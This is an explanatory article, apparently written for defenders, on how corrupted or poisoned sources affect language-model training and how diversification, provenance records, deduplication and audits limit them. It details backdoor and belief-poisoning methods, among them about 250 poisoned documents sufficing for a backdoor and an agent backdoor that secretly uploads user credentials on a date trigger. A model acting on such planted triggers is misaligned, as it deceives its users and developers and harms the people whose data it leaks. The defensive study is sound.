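# Diversifying and auditing training data to limit the influence of a corrupted source

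## What a corrupted data source is and how it affects a model

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers start with a network containing billions of adjustable numbers, feed it text, and change the numbers slightly after each passage so that the actual continuation becomes more probable. The model tends to pick up whatever recurs in the text, including errors and planted falsehoods as well as grammar and geography. The training corpus, which is all the data used in this process, can run to trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), too many for any staff to read.

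Most training text comes from people the developers don't know. A few of them may tamper with it on purpose, and many more are mistaken. Developers can diversify the data by spreading it over independent sources and limiting how much each contributes. They can also audit the data and the finished model for problems that got in anyway. How well either method works depends on who supplied the data and what kind of damage bad data can do.

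### Where data enters and who controls it

Data enters a model in stages. Few companies publish what they use at each stage, but the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, released everything that went into Olmo 3, its family of mid-sized language models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole sequence.

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most data. The model sees raw text and learns to continue it. Olmo 3's pretraining mix holds 5.93 trillion tokens. Of these, 76.1% come from web pages collected by Common Crawl, a nonprofit that copies much of the public web and gives the copies away. Academic PDFs add 13.6% and program code 6.9%. Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks together supply only 0.04%.

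Several parties control which web text reaches a model's pretraining data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, point out that a site's owner decides what can appear on a page, whoever runs the crawl decides what gets copied, and the model developer decides what survives filtering. Outsiders can also post comments on pages they do not own, so nearly anyone with an internet connection can write text that may end up in pretraining data. Graf and colleagues found comment systems on 3.4% of the 181,857 pages they scanned.

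A freshly pretrained model continues text but makes a poor assistant. Post-training makes it a better one, and usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate examples of a request followed by a good answer. One version of Olmo 3 learned from about 2.27 million of these examples. Annotators write some of them, and other AI models write many. According to *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), organisations typically rely on crowdsourcing or open-source communities to collect them. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) also mentions outside contractors.

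Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, consider post-training better guarded than pretraining because companies often check their post-training data by hand. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) also notes that ordinary web users cannot reach this data. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, are more concerned because third parties often supply the data and developers cannot always verify its integrity. Both views can be true, since fewer people can reach the fine-tuning set but each of them can supply a larger share of it. A thousand bad examples would make up about 0.04% of Olmo 3's 2.27 million fine-tuning examples, while a thousand bad documents would make up about 0.00003% of the 3.87 billion in its pretraining mix.

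Developers next use preference data, which consists of pairs of answers to the same request with one marked as better. They either train a separate scoring model on these pairs and optimise the assistant against its scores (reinforcement learning from human feedback), or adjust the assistant on the pairs directly (direct preference optimisation, DPO). Whoever or whatever marks the pairs controls what the model treats as a good answer. The marker may be a paid rater, but it need not be a person. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues paired answers from a large model, Qwen 3 32B, with answers from a far smaller one, Qwen 3 0.6B, and always marked the large model's answer as better.

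This last example involves synthetic data (text generated by another model), which is now used in most stages of training. The fine-tuning answers for the same version of Olmo 3 came largely from two outside models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. The company that built the generating model controls this kind of data, and anyone who managed to influence that model's training controls it indirectly.

A model trained on synthetic text may pick up traits that a person reading the text would not notice. In *You Didn't Have to Say it like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) instructed a "teacher" model to love a particular animal, had it paraphrase unrelated passages, and trained a "student" model on the paraphrases. The student's preference for the animal rose by up to 19 percentage points, and the effect appeared even when the passages expressed dislike of the animal. Researchers call this subliminal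 learning, but they disagree about how widely it occurs. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves compute by training only a small set of numbers added to the model.

### What counts as one source

A source is the party or channel that controls a portion of the data, such as a website operator, a vendor, a group of annotators or a model that generates text. Two files that the same person can change count as one source, even if they have different names, because they can be corrupted together.

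Suppose a developer has 1,200 pages of printer reviews, 100 from each of twelve web domains. One publishing company owns eight of the domains, four unconnected owners run the other four, and a single crawl collected all the pages. The developer has twelve sources if each domain counts as a source, five if each owner does, and one if each crawl does.

| Unit of counting | Number of sources | Most pages under one party's control |
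|---|---|---|
| Web domain | 12 | 100 (8%) |
| Company or owner | 5 | 800 (67%) |
| Crawl | 1 | 1,200 (100%) |

The number of pages affected by a corrupted source depends on the type of failure. An intruder who steals the password to one site gains access to 100 pages, while an instruction from the publisher's head office to favour a certain brand affects 800. A fault in the crawl's text-extraction software can affect every page in the set. A developer who only spreads the data over twelve domains has some protection against a stolen password but very little against an instruction from the head office.

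In real datasets, sources that are listed separately can share an origin. Ettinger and colleagues list a collection of mathematical web pages, 2.56% of the Olmo 3 pretraining mix, separately from Common Crawl, but those pages are reprocessed from Common Crawl, so about 78.7% of the mix depends on one crawl. The prompts in their 200,000 preference pairs come from 21 datasets, but models from one company, Alibaba, wrote both answers to every prompt. What looks like one source can also contain many independent ones. Wikipedia is a single domain with a vast number of independent editors, each of whom controls only a small part of it for a short time.

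### Deliberate poisoning and accidental corruption

Data poisoning is a deliberate attack, which *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) defines as the injection of crafted malicious samples into a training set to manipulate the model's behaviour. A poisoned document is one such sample, whether the attacker wrote it from scratch or altered an existing document. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) found that some researchers also use "poisoning" to mean tampering with the training procedure itself, which is a different problem that care over data sources will not solve.

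A data source can also be corrupted by accident. Raters who share a prejudice will reproduce it in their labels, and a broad crawl can collect material that is illegal to possess. Zhang and colleagues found that HH-RLHF, a widely used public set of preference judgements, marks some unsafe answers as the preferred ones, and they filtered those out before training. Ettinger and colleagues filtered private documents, such as bank statements, out of their PDFs, which removed 4.9% of the collection at that point. They also filtered mentions of other AI developers, and reasoning that reflected "Chinese political values", from the model-written answers.

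Some accidental effects are harder to spot by reading the data. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that a model can pick up a habit of agreeing with the user from preference data that looks neutral. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) links misaligned behaviour to how people write about AI.

The same measures apply to deliberate corruption and to honest mistakes. Limiting one vendor's share of the data works whether the vendor is hostile or careless, and a reviewer who samples the labels will find bad ones without having to know why they are bad. An attacker, however, can adapt to these defences. Graf and colleagues assume an attacker who runs the publicly released filtering tools on a text before posting it. An honest mistake isn't designed to get past a filter, but it may appear on thousands of unconnected websites at once,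 in which case adding more independent sources only adds more copies of it.

### Three kinds of harm

Corrupted data can make a model worse in general, give it a false or slanted view of some subject, or teach it a behaviour that stays dormant until a cue appears. These harms differ mainly in who can notice them.

**General loss of quality** is the easiest effect to see. A model trained on faulty code writes code that does not run, and its user finds out within minutes. One source can make a large difference even without apparent corruption. Ettinger and colleagues replaced the programming examples in a small fine-tuning mix with another public dataset, which nobody suspected had been tampered with. The average score over nine benchmarks fell from 39.2 to 34.5, and the score on one programming test from 35.4 to 22.6. The mathematics score barely changed (74.6 to 74.4). Developers run such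 benchmarks routinely, so they have a fair chance of catching this kind of damage before users do.

**Belief manipulation** changes a model's answers about a subject for all users in ordinary use. Zhang and colleagues wrote dialogues in which an assistant always favoured one side of a comparison, such as HP over Epson printers, and made them 0.1% of the pretraining data. The bias was still measurable after fine-tuning and preference training on other data. When asked about Texas and California, their largest poisoned model, with 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), answered that Texas is slightly smaller and gave a figure in square miles for each state. Texas is larger by more than 100,000 square miles.

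A user who knows American geography would catch that error, but one who asks which printer is more reliable gets a plausible answer and has no reason to doubt it. Ordinary post-training may remove some of the bias. Graf and colleagues planted preferences between rival companies in much smaller models, and after instruction tuning about 40% of the effect remained at 65 million parameters but less than 15% at 709 million. It is not known whether that trend continues in models hundreds of times larger.

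A **backdoor** is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular cue, called the trigger. The trigger can be a rare word or a whole sentence. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) also lists writing styles and, for models that accept pictures, visual patterns too faint to see. In the simplest demonstration, a model answers in gibberish whenever the trigger appears. Zhang and colleagues built such models and found that, without the trigger, their output was indistinguishable in fluency from that of clean models.

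An ordinary user of a backdoored model notices nothing until the trigger appears, possibly in a web page that the assistant has fetched to answer a question. The developer may not notice either, because, as Souly and colleagues observe, typical evaluations can miss behaviour that appears only under a specific condition. A backdoor that makes the model comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse is more serious than one that produces gibberish, and Souly and colleagues created one by corrupting fine-tuning data. When Zhang and colleagues tried to plant a similar backdoor during pretraining, it did not survive standard safety training, so the danger depends on when the bad data enters training as well as what it is meant to do. Both experiments dealt with text, while *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* examines triggers that set off an action by a software agent.

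### Limiting a source and finding what got through

Diversification takes place before and during training and is meant to limit what any one party can do to the model, including parties nobody suspects. Developers audit first the dataset and later the trained model to find and remove particular bad items and behaviours.

Diversification and auditing cannot replace each other. Diverse data can still produce a backdoored model, because some backdoors need so few documents that one small source can supply them all. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, about 250 documents were enough, however much clean data surrounded them. Audits can miss a backdoor too, because reviewers mostly find what they know to look for, and the model behaves normally for a tester who doesn't have the trigger.

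## When data from other sources weakens poisoning and when it does not

Most developers pool documents from every source and train one model on the result. Adding good data from other sources lowers the poison rate but leaves the number of poisoned documents unchanged, so it reduces the harm only if the harm depends on the rate.

Suppose a corpus of one million documents contains 250 poisoned ones, a poison rate of 0.025%. Adding 99 million clean documents lowers the rate to 0.00025%, but the model still trains on all 250 poisoned documents. The added data would reduce the harm a hundredfold if harm is proportional to the poison rate, but would not reduce it if harm depends only on the number of poisoned documents.

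### Backdoors

Souly and colleagues studied poisoned pretraining data by fixing the number of poisoned documents while increasing the amount of clean data. Earlier research assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the corpus. Large models look fairly safe under that assumption because few attackers could place enough text. For Olmo 3, 0.1% of the pretraining mix would be almost six billion tokens.

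The researchers trained 72 models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule of thumb for using computing power efficiently, so the smallest models were trained on 12 billion tokens and the largest on 260 billion. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount, to vary the amount of clean data while keeping the model size the same. They inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in each training set and ran every combination three times with different random seeds.

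Souly and colleagues measured the gibberish backdoor by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. They compared what each model wrote with and without the trigger on 300 test prompts, and counted the backdoor as working if perplexity rose by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise was above 200 at the end of training for models of every size. With 100 documents, the attack failed at every size. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. The largest model trained on more than twenty times as much clean data as the smallest, but the extra data did not visibly weaken the attack.

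With 250 documents, the smallest model had the weakest backdoor. In the curves published by Anthropic, the AI company that ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, that model ends at a rise of about 240, while the other three end between roughly 400 and 520. If dilution were at work, the smallest model should have had the strongest backdoor, since it had the least clean data. With 500 documents, the four sizes finish close together.

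A second set of experiments tested a different behaviour, switching from English to German after the trigger, in Pythia, an existing open model with 6.9 billion parameters. Souly and colleagues resumed its training from the halfway point with poison rates between 0.1% and 5%. At every rate, success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on. They also resumed training from three different points in the original run, the last of which came after four times as much clean text as the first. All three models learned the backdoor after about four batches of purely poisoned text.

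Besides the number of poisoned examples, their density within a batch (the group of examples a model processes before each adjustment of its numbers) mattered. When many sat in the same batch, the attack needed more of them. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate adjustments to learn a backdoor, but they did not test this directly. The effect appeared only at densities that a real attacker would be unlikely to reach.

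Fine-tuning allowed a harder test of dilution, because the runs take little compute and the amount of clean data can vary a hundredfold while the model stays fixed. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the attack's success rate. They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's public service, to switch into German. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80%, whether the whole dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

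They also fitted a formula to the Llama results. With *n* examples in total and *b* of them poisoned, it gives

success rate ≈ 0.86 × *n*^(−0.86^*b*)

The formula does include the size of the dataset, *n*, but each further poisoned example multiplies the exponent on *n* by 0.86, so the effect of dataset size soon fades. According to this formula, an 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas would fit the same points, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but any formula that fits must depend only weakly on *n*.

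### How constant the number is

The number of poisoned examples needed varies a good deal with the training set-up. In the GPT-3.5 runs, Souly and colleagues found that lowering the learning rate, which sets how far each adjustment moves the model, raised the number needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. But for a given behaviour and way of training, the number stays nearly constant as the clean data grows.

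Two studies from autumn 2026 looked at harder behaviours. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model that carries out tasks by issuing computer commands. Once the system date reached 2026, the backdoored model added a command that uploaded the user's credentials. Across 161 runs, they used 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones. They counted a backdoor as installed when the hidden command appeared in at least 90% of triggered requests. No backdoor met this threshold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up about half the data, but installation became common from about 1,000. They found no steady trend when they grouped the runs by the percentage of examples that were poisoned.

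This supports the view that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data. However, the amount of clean data varied only fourfold, and 750 poisoned examples among 3,181 clean ones is still a share of 19%. The runs are strong evidence that a high share cannot make up for a low count, but much weaker evidence that 1,000 poisoned examples would still work among a million clean ones.

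Near the threshold, how well poisoning works depends a lot on chance. At one setting, Pallakonda and colleagues ran the same recipe with four random seeds and got success rates from 23% to 99.7%, although the runs had almost the same training loss, the usual measure of how well a model fits its data. A developer who finds that a certain number of bad examples did no harm in one run can't count on the same result in the next.

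The other study, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a backdoor during pretraining that made a software agent run an attacker's command. All its models were trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so the count and rate of poisoned tokens changed together and the results cannot separate their effects. At the lowest rate, 0.0005%, or about 500,000 poisoned tokens, the 4-billion-parameter model still sometimes ran the command. That is close to the 420,000 tokens that produced gibberish in the earlier work. However, the study counted an attack as successful if at least one of 32 attempts produced the command.

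Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they tested a narrow set of simple behaviours and did not put their pretraining backdoors through realistic post-training. Anthropic adds that the pattern may not hold for much larger models, and that earlier researchers found it harder to plant backdoors that insert flaws into code or get around safety training. The 2026 results support the caution about complex behaviours, because attacks aimed at them needed more poison or succeeded less often. However, neither study found that clean data had begun to protect the model.

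### Why more clean data does so little

One explanation is that nothing in the clean data contradicts the backdoor. Training changes a model only to the extent that its predictions are wrong. A page about gardening that doesn't contain the trigger string doesn't correct what the model does after that string, and neither do ten billion such pages. The count experiments are consistent with this hypothesis but don't prove it.

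A smaller experiment by Souly and colleagues provides better support. They took GPT-3.5 models with the German-switching backdoor and trained them further on German questions with English answers, which opposed the backdoor's behaviour but did not contain its trigger. With 100 of these examples, the backdoor's success rate dropped below 30%. The same treatment brought it almost to zero in Pythia.

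Unrelated clean data can also weaken a backdoor if the model trains on it after the poison. When Souly and colleagues put all the poison at the start of a Llama fine-tuning run, the attack's success rate fell to nearly zero after about 100,000 clean examples. The two experiments used different models and behaviours, so the ratio between 100 and 100,000 only roughly indicates how much more effective an opposing example is. The backdoor decayed even more slowly in continued pretraining. A developer who pools data from all sources seldom gets this benefit, because new poison keeps arriving with the clean text.

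To use opposing examples deliberately, a developer has to know what behaviour to oppose. This is feasible for a known danger, such as compliance with harmful requests, but much harder for an unknown one, where diversity helps only if some of the added text happens to contradict the poisoned behaviour.

A second explanation is that larger models learn more from each example, so in the 72-model experiment their greater sensitivity may have cancelled out the greater dilution of the poison. Model size and clean data grew together in the main comparison, and the runs that varied only the data covered just a fourfold range. The agent experiments isolate the effect of model size because the data stayed the same. With one kind of trigger and a poison rate of 0.1%, the success rate was 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. This fits the idea that larger models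 need fewer poisoned examples, at least for this behaviour.

The same experiments show that the first explanation is incomplete. The trigger behind those figures was an ordinary-looking file path. A string of rare characters reached only 10.5% in the largest model, even though ordinary text is even less likely to contradict it. The absence of contradiction may therefore explain why dilution fails, but it does not predict how readily a model learns a particular trigger.

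Clean data can even make a backdoor harder to notice. In the runs by Pallakonda and colleagues, the models learned from the clean examples when *not* to issue the hidden command. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 backdoored models issued the command on no more than 2% of ordinary requests. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 stayed within that limit. A developer who adds clean data to such a mixture may therefore only hide the backdoor better, without removing it.

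### Planted beliefs

Unlike a backdoor's trigger, the subject of a planted belief comes up in ordinary text. If a poisoned source praises one aircraft maker, other sources can praise its rival, so one might expect dilution to work better against planted beliefs than against backdoors.

Graf and colleagues measured the effect with three pairs of rivals: Citroen and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. For each pair, they wrote 60 short questions with answers that favoured one side, mixed 40 of them into the pretraining data and kept 20 for testing. They trained models of five sizes at three poison rates, with about 40 tokens of text per parameter. They then tested whether each answer was more probable under the model with the favoured name in it than with the names swapped. In clean models, the favoured version was more probable 52% to 55% of the time before fine-tuning and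 51% to 57% afterwards. The table shows how many percentage points higher each poisoned model scored than a clean model of the same size at the same stage, before and after fine-tuning on clean data.

| Parameters | Before: 0.001% poison | Before: 0.01% | Before: 0.1% | After: 0.001% | After: 0.01% | After: 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +9.5 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +5.5 | +7.4 |
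| 150 million | +4.7 | +16.0 | +20.1 | +3.1 | +5.3 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +15.1 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +2.9 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +17.6 | +20.7 | +1.5 | +2.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +18.7 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +3.3 | +2.6 |

Within each row, a lower poison rate mostly comes with a smaller shift before fine-tuning. Dilution could explain this, but so could the smaller number of poisoned tokens, since every model in a row was trained on the same amount of text. Comparing different rows separates these explanations. A 709-million-parameter model is trained on eleven times as much text as a 65-million-parameter one, so a tenth of the poison rate still gives it about the same number of poisoned tokens.

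| Poisoned tokens (approximate) | Parameters | Poison rate | Shift before fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 260,000 | 65 million | 0.01% | +9.5 |
| 280,000 | 709 million | 0.001% | +11.1 |
| 520,000 | 1.3 billion | 0.001% | +11.2 |
| 600,000 | 150 million | 0.01% | +16.0 |
| 2.6 million | 65 million | 0.1% | +18.6 |
| 2.8 million | 709 million | 0.01% | +17.6 |

With the rows sorted this way, the shift follows the amount of poison fairly closely and levels off near 20 points. The two middle rows fit less well. The model with ten times the poison rate shifted almost five points further on a similar amount of poison, so dilution may have some effect. The table is not conclusive, because model size changes along with the data in all these comparisons and the test sets are small. It does rule out the expectation that cutting the poison rate tenfold also cuts the bias tenfold.

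The levelling-off explains why a hundredfold change in rate mattered so little in the largest model. Even at the lowest rate, the 1.3-billion-parameter model was trained on about 520,000 poisoned tokens, which was enough to produce more than half of the largest shift seen at that size. The poison also consisted of only 40 texts, repeated many times. If a question and its answer take about 50 tokens, the model saw each text about 260 times at the lowest rate and 26,000 times at the highest. After the first 260 copies, more repetition probably taught it little.

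After fine-tuning, the biases at the three rates were within a point of each other in the 1.3-billion-parameter model, but in the smallest model a higher rate still left a larger bias. The section on tracing and removing planted behaviour covers how well it survives post-training in other studies.

Graf and colleagues varied the amount of clean web text, but not the share of it that compared Boeing and Airbus. Their results therefore apply to dilution with general text, most of which is unrelated to either company. Text with arguments for the other side might weaken the poisoning much more.

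Suppose, as a simplification, that a model's preference matched the share of pages favouring each side. A corpus has 1,000 pages comparing HP and Epson printers, half favouring each, and an attacker adds 500 that favour HP. HP now has 1,000 of 1,500 pages, or 67%. Adding a million pages on gardening would not change that share. Adding 1,000 evenly split pages on printers would bring it down to 60%, and 3,500 such pages would bring it down to 55%. If independent reviewers instead added 500 pages favouring Epson, the share would return to 50%.

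A language model does not count votes like this, and there is little direct evidence that data from other sources weakens poisoned beliefs. The German-switching experiment suggests a similar effect, but it tested a backdoor. The Texas example from Zhang and colleagues shows the risk of relying on opposing text alone. The true areas of Texas and California appear all over the web, yet the poisoning still worked, presumably because the false comparisons far outnumbered the true ones. There has to be enough opposing text on the particular question, and even a large, varied corpus can hold very little about a minor product or a little-known person.

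### General quality

Dilution works best against a general loss of quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, trained models of 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text with varying amounts of poison, either gibberish or unexpected French. They then measured perplexity on clean text and compared each model with a clean twin of the same size, trained for the same time. Over the range they tested, the relative increase in perplexity followed a power law,

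loss of quality ≈ *C* × (poison rate)^*a*

where *C* and *a* are numbers fitted to the results. The exponent *a* determines what dilution is worth. If *a* is 1, cutting the poison rate to a tenth cuts the damage to a tenth. At 1.5 the damage falls to about 3%, and at 0.5 only to about 32%.

Halder and colleagues found that the exponent changed with model size and over the course of training, so no single value applies. They report that it starts near 1. In the larger models it then rises, so dilution weakens poisoning more than proportionally. In the smaller ones it falls as training goes on, and if it came close to zero, dilution would have almost no effect.

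Exponents that aren't whole numbers are surprising. The model's error on clean text is like the height of a bowl's surface, with the clean model at the bottom. A small amount of poison moves the model sideways by a distance proportional to the poison rate. Because the bowl is flat at the bottom, the error rises in proportion to the square of that distance. Doubling the poison would then quadruple the added error, so the exponent *a* would be 2. Halder and colleagues prove that this holds generally when the errors vary smoothly and the model has settled at such a minimum. Their measured exponents differ from 2, so something in the training breaks those conditions. They suggest that rare but informative examples are responsible.

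To see how, they solved a much simpler model of learning in which every example bears on exactly one subject. With one million subjects and two million examples, of which 2,000 are poisoned, a typical subject has two examples. About 2,000 subjects also get a poisoned one, which has a large influence because those subjects have so few other examples. If eight million clean examples are then added, spread evenly, the number of affected subjects stays at about 2,000, since it depends only on the number of poisoned examples. But each affected subject now has ten clean examples instead of two, so the poisoned example has less influence.

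When clean data is scarce on every subject, in this theory, damage grows in proportion to the poison rate, because a higher rate means more subjects hit and each hit is about equally bad. When clean data is plentiful everywhere, the poison is a thin layer on every subject and the damage grows with the square of the rate. (Both statements hold the maximum pull of any one example fixed. If that limit adjusts to the poison rate, the exponents change, but the two cases still differ.)

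The theory was built for average quality, but it can also help us think about the other harms by analogy, though Halder and colleagues did not test this. A rare trigger is like a subject with no clean examples, so nothing competes with the poison however large the corpus grows. A preference between two printer brands is like a subject with a few clean examples. Halder and colleagues also say that the link between their simple model and real language models rests on assumptions that have yet to be established. They used higher poison rates than most backdoor studies, so their power law may not extend to rates like 0.00016%.

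At such low rates, the loss of quality is too small to notice. In the agent experiments, the 4-billion-parameter models with 0.1% poison averaged 58.5% on benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the clean model.

### What additional sources buy

All of this assumes that the added data is clean, which it may not be. Souly and colleagues point out that a larger dataset gives attackers more places to insert text, while the amount they need stays about the same. Suppose each source has a 1 in 1,000 chance of belonging to someone who will plant 250 documents, enough to create a backdoor. The chance that at least one source contains such a set is 1% with 10 sources, 9.5% with 100, and 63% with 1,000. In this example, adding sources makes a backdoor more likely, unless each source is limited to fewer documents than an attacker needs.

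The trade-off favours diversification more for the other harms. A thousand small sources, a few of them bad, will usually lower average quality less than one large source that fails completely. They also make it more likely that another document in the corpus contradicts a planted claim.

| Harm | What mainly governs it | What more diverse data buys |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | The number of poisoned documents, and whether any training data opposes the behaviour | Very little from unrelated data; each new source is another way in |
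| Belief manipulation | The amount of poison, up to a ceiling, and probably the amount of opposing text on the same subject | Some protection where independent sources cover that subject; little elsewhere |
| General loss of quality | The poison rate, by a power law whose exponent varies with model size and training time | Real dilution, in most of the cases measured |

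## Counting the sources and limiting each one's share

To keep each source below the number of documents an attacker needs, a developer has to know who controls each document. The developer first chooses the unit of control, then records the origin of every document, groups the sources that one party controls, measures how much the corpus depends on the largest groups, and caps them. Errors in the early steps make the later ones ineffective. For example, a cap on each website's share does little against someone who owns two hundred websites.

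### Choosing a unit and recording provenance

As the printer reviews showed, no single unit of control covers every kind of failure, so it is better for a developer to record several units for each document and count sources by each one.

Provenance is the record of where a piece of data came from, when, and what has happened to it since. For a web page, a useful record gives the full address, the domain, the owner if known, the crawl date and the version of the software that extracted the text. For a fine-tuning example, it gives the vendor and a code for the individual annotator. For synthetic text, it gives the generating model, its version and the prompt. A hash, a short fingerprint computed from the text, lets anyone check later whether the document has changed.

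Text that a model has rewritten needs two entries in the record of sources, one for the original website and one for the model. Some developers have a model rephrase web pages before training, and Graf and colleagues tested how this affects poisoned text. Rewriting removed gibberish and repeated instructions, but about two-thirds of the planted claims about rival companies survived. The website's author therefore still controls much of what the text claims, while the model controls the wording. An auditor needs the website's entry to trace a false claim to the site that made it, and the model's entry to find the documents affected by a faulty model, which may have passed on traits that a reader can't see.

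Published records often describe whole datasets rather than individual documents. *Dolma* (2024), which presents the three-trillion-token corpus built for the first OLMo models, includes a datasheet, a standard questionnaire about how and why a dataset was made. The sources listed include a web scrape, academic PDFs, program code, Wikipedia and Wikibooks, and public-domain books from Project Gutenberg. A datasheet helps someone decide whether to use a corpus, but it cannot show which documents to remove if one website turns out to be corrupt. Identifying those documents requires a separate record for each one, kept through every stage of filtering and mixing.

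### The effective number of sources

A plain count of sources hides how unequal they are. If one source supplies half of a corpus and 500 others supply 0.1% each, the corpus has 501 sources, but half of it still depends on one party. The effective number of sources takes this into account:

effective number = 1 / (sum of the squared shares of all sources)

The large source contributes 0.5² = 0.25 to the sum of squared shares. The 500 small ones together contribute 500 × 0.001² = 0.0005. Dividing 1 by 0.2505 gives about 4, so this corpus is as concentrated as one with four equal sources. The sum is also the chance that two documents picked at random come from the same source, here about one in four. Economists use the same sum to measure how much a few companies dominate a market.

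The effective number of sources depends on what is counted as a source. The 1,200 printer reviews described earlier have an effective number of 12 by web domain, 2.1 by owner and 1 by crawl. For the Olmo 3 pretraining mix, counted by how the data was collected, it is about 1.7. Counting the mathematical web pages as part of Common Crawl, where they came from, lowers it to about 1.6. These low figures are relevant to the risk of a fault in the crawl or text extraction, but not to the risk from a dishonest website owner, because the web portion comes from millions of owners.

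A source's share also depends on whether one counts documents or tokens. According to Graf and colleagues, Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents available in Dolma 3, the pool from which the Olmo 3 mix was drawn. In the final mix, it supplies about 81% of the documents and 76.1% of the tokens. The developers kept a larger fraction of the academic PDFs than of the web pages, and the PDFs are longer, at about 9,600 tokens each compared with 1,400 for a web page. Tracking both measures is useful because a source can stay within a limit on documents and still supply a great deal of text.

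The effective number of sources is a poor guide to backdoor risk because squaring the shares gives small sources almost no weight. A source with 250 documents in a corpus of 100 million has almost no effect on the number. A corpus of 400,000 sources with 250 documents each would have a very high effective number, 400,000, even though any one of them could supply enough poisoned documents for the simple backdoors tested so far.

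### Copies and other false diversity

Graf and colleagues point out that two other widely used open corpora, DCLM and FineWeb, come entirely from Common Crawl. Someone who combines them with Dolma 3 gets three filterings of much the same crawl.

Even datasets with no documents in common can share an origin. In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) trained separate parts of a model on a public mix and on seven other datasets, which simulated data that different owners might keep private. Two of the seven, news and creative writing, came from the same filtered Common Crawl collection as the public mix, and a classifier had sorted the pages by type. This was a reasonable way to simulate private data, but a source count would have to treat all three datasets as one source. A search for duplicates would not reveal the connection, since no page appears in more than one set.

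Synthetic data raises the same problem. Drawing prompts from many datasets doesn't make up for having one company's models write all the answers, as with Olmo 3's preference pairs.

Syndication can inflate a count of sources. If 300 newspapers print the same agency report, counting by domain gives 300 sources, although one newsroom wrote it. Developers deal with this through deduplication, which removes repeated text. The simplest method compares hashes and catches only exact copies. Methods for near-duplicates measure how many short runs of words two documents share.

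The sentence "The new printer from Acme jams far less often than its rivals" contains ten runs of three words. If another site changes "rivals" to "competitors", nine of the ten runs remain. The two versions have eleven different runs between them, so the overlap is 9/11, or 82%, and a filter that removes anything above 80% would catch the copy. A third site might write "Compared with other machines, Acme's latest model rarely suffers a paper jam." The claim is the same but the overlap is zero, so the filter keeps it, as it would keep a translation. A language model can produce thousands of such paraphrases at almost no cost.

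Deduplication also has to cover the whole corpus at once. Common Crawl publishes a new crawl every month, and the same page can appear in many of them. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, found one article by the Russian state broadcaster RT at least 17 times in the crawls of 2023. A developer who deduplicated each crawl separately could keep all 17 copies. Ettinger and colleagues built software to deduplicate trillions of tokens together, which would reduce those copies to one.

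Planted comments escape deduplication for another reason. When Graf and colleagues added a document-level deduplication step to their simulated pipeline, just as many poisoned comments survived, because each sat on a page with its own article and the pages as a whole did not resemble each other.

Deduplication should come before measuring each source's share, since copies inflate it. A list of where each deleted copy appeared is also useful, because identical text on hundreds of unknown sites may mean that they share an operator, although it is ordinary for hundreds of newspapers to carry the same news agency report.

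### The Pravda network

The best-documented case of one operator with many domains is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Russian material in dozens of languages. VIGINUM, a French government agency, exposed it in February 2024. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a model for European languages, reports over 190 sites and 3.6 million articles in 2024. The Czech news site Centrum.cz, in *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty*, cites research by Russian exiles that identifies a web developer from Crimea as the network's sole founder and operator.

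The sites differ in name and language but share their material. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, found that they collect posts from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers instead of writing their own, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). Centrum.cz reports that the German broadcaster NDR traced 80% of the sources on the German site to channels on Telegram, a messaging service.

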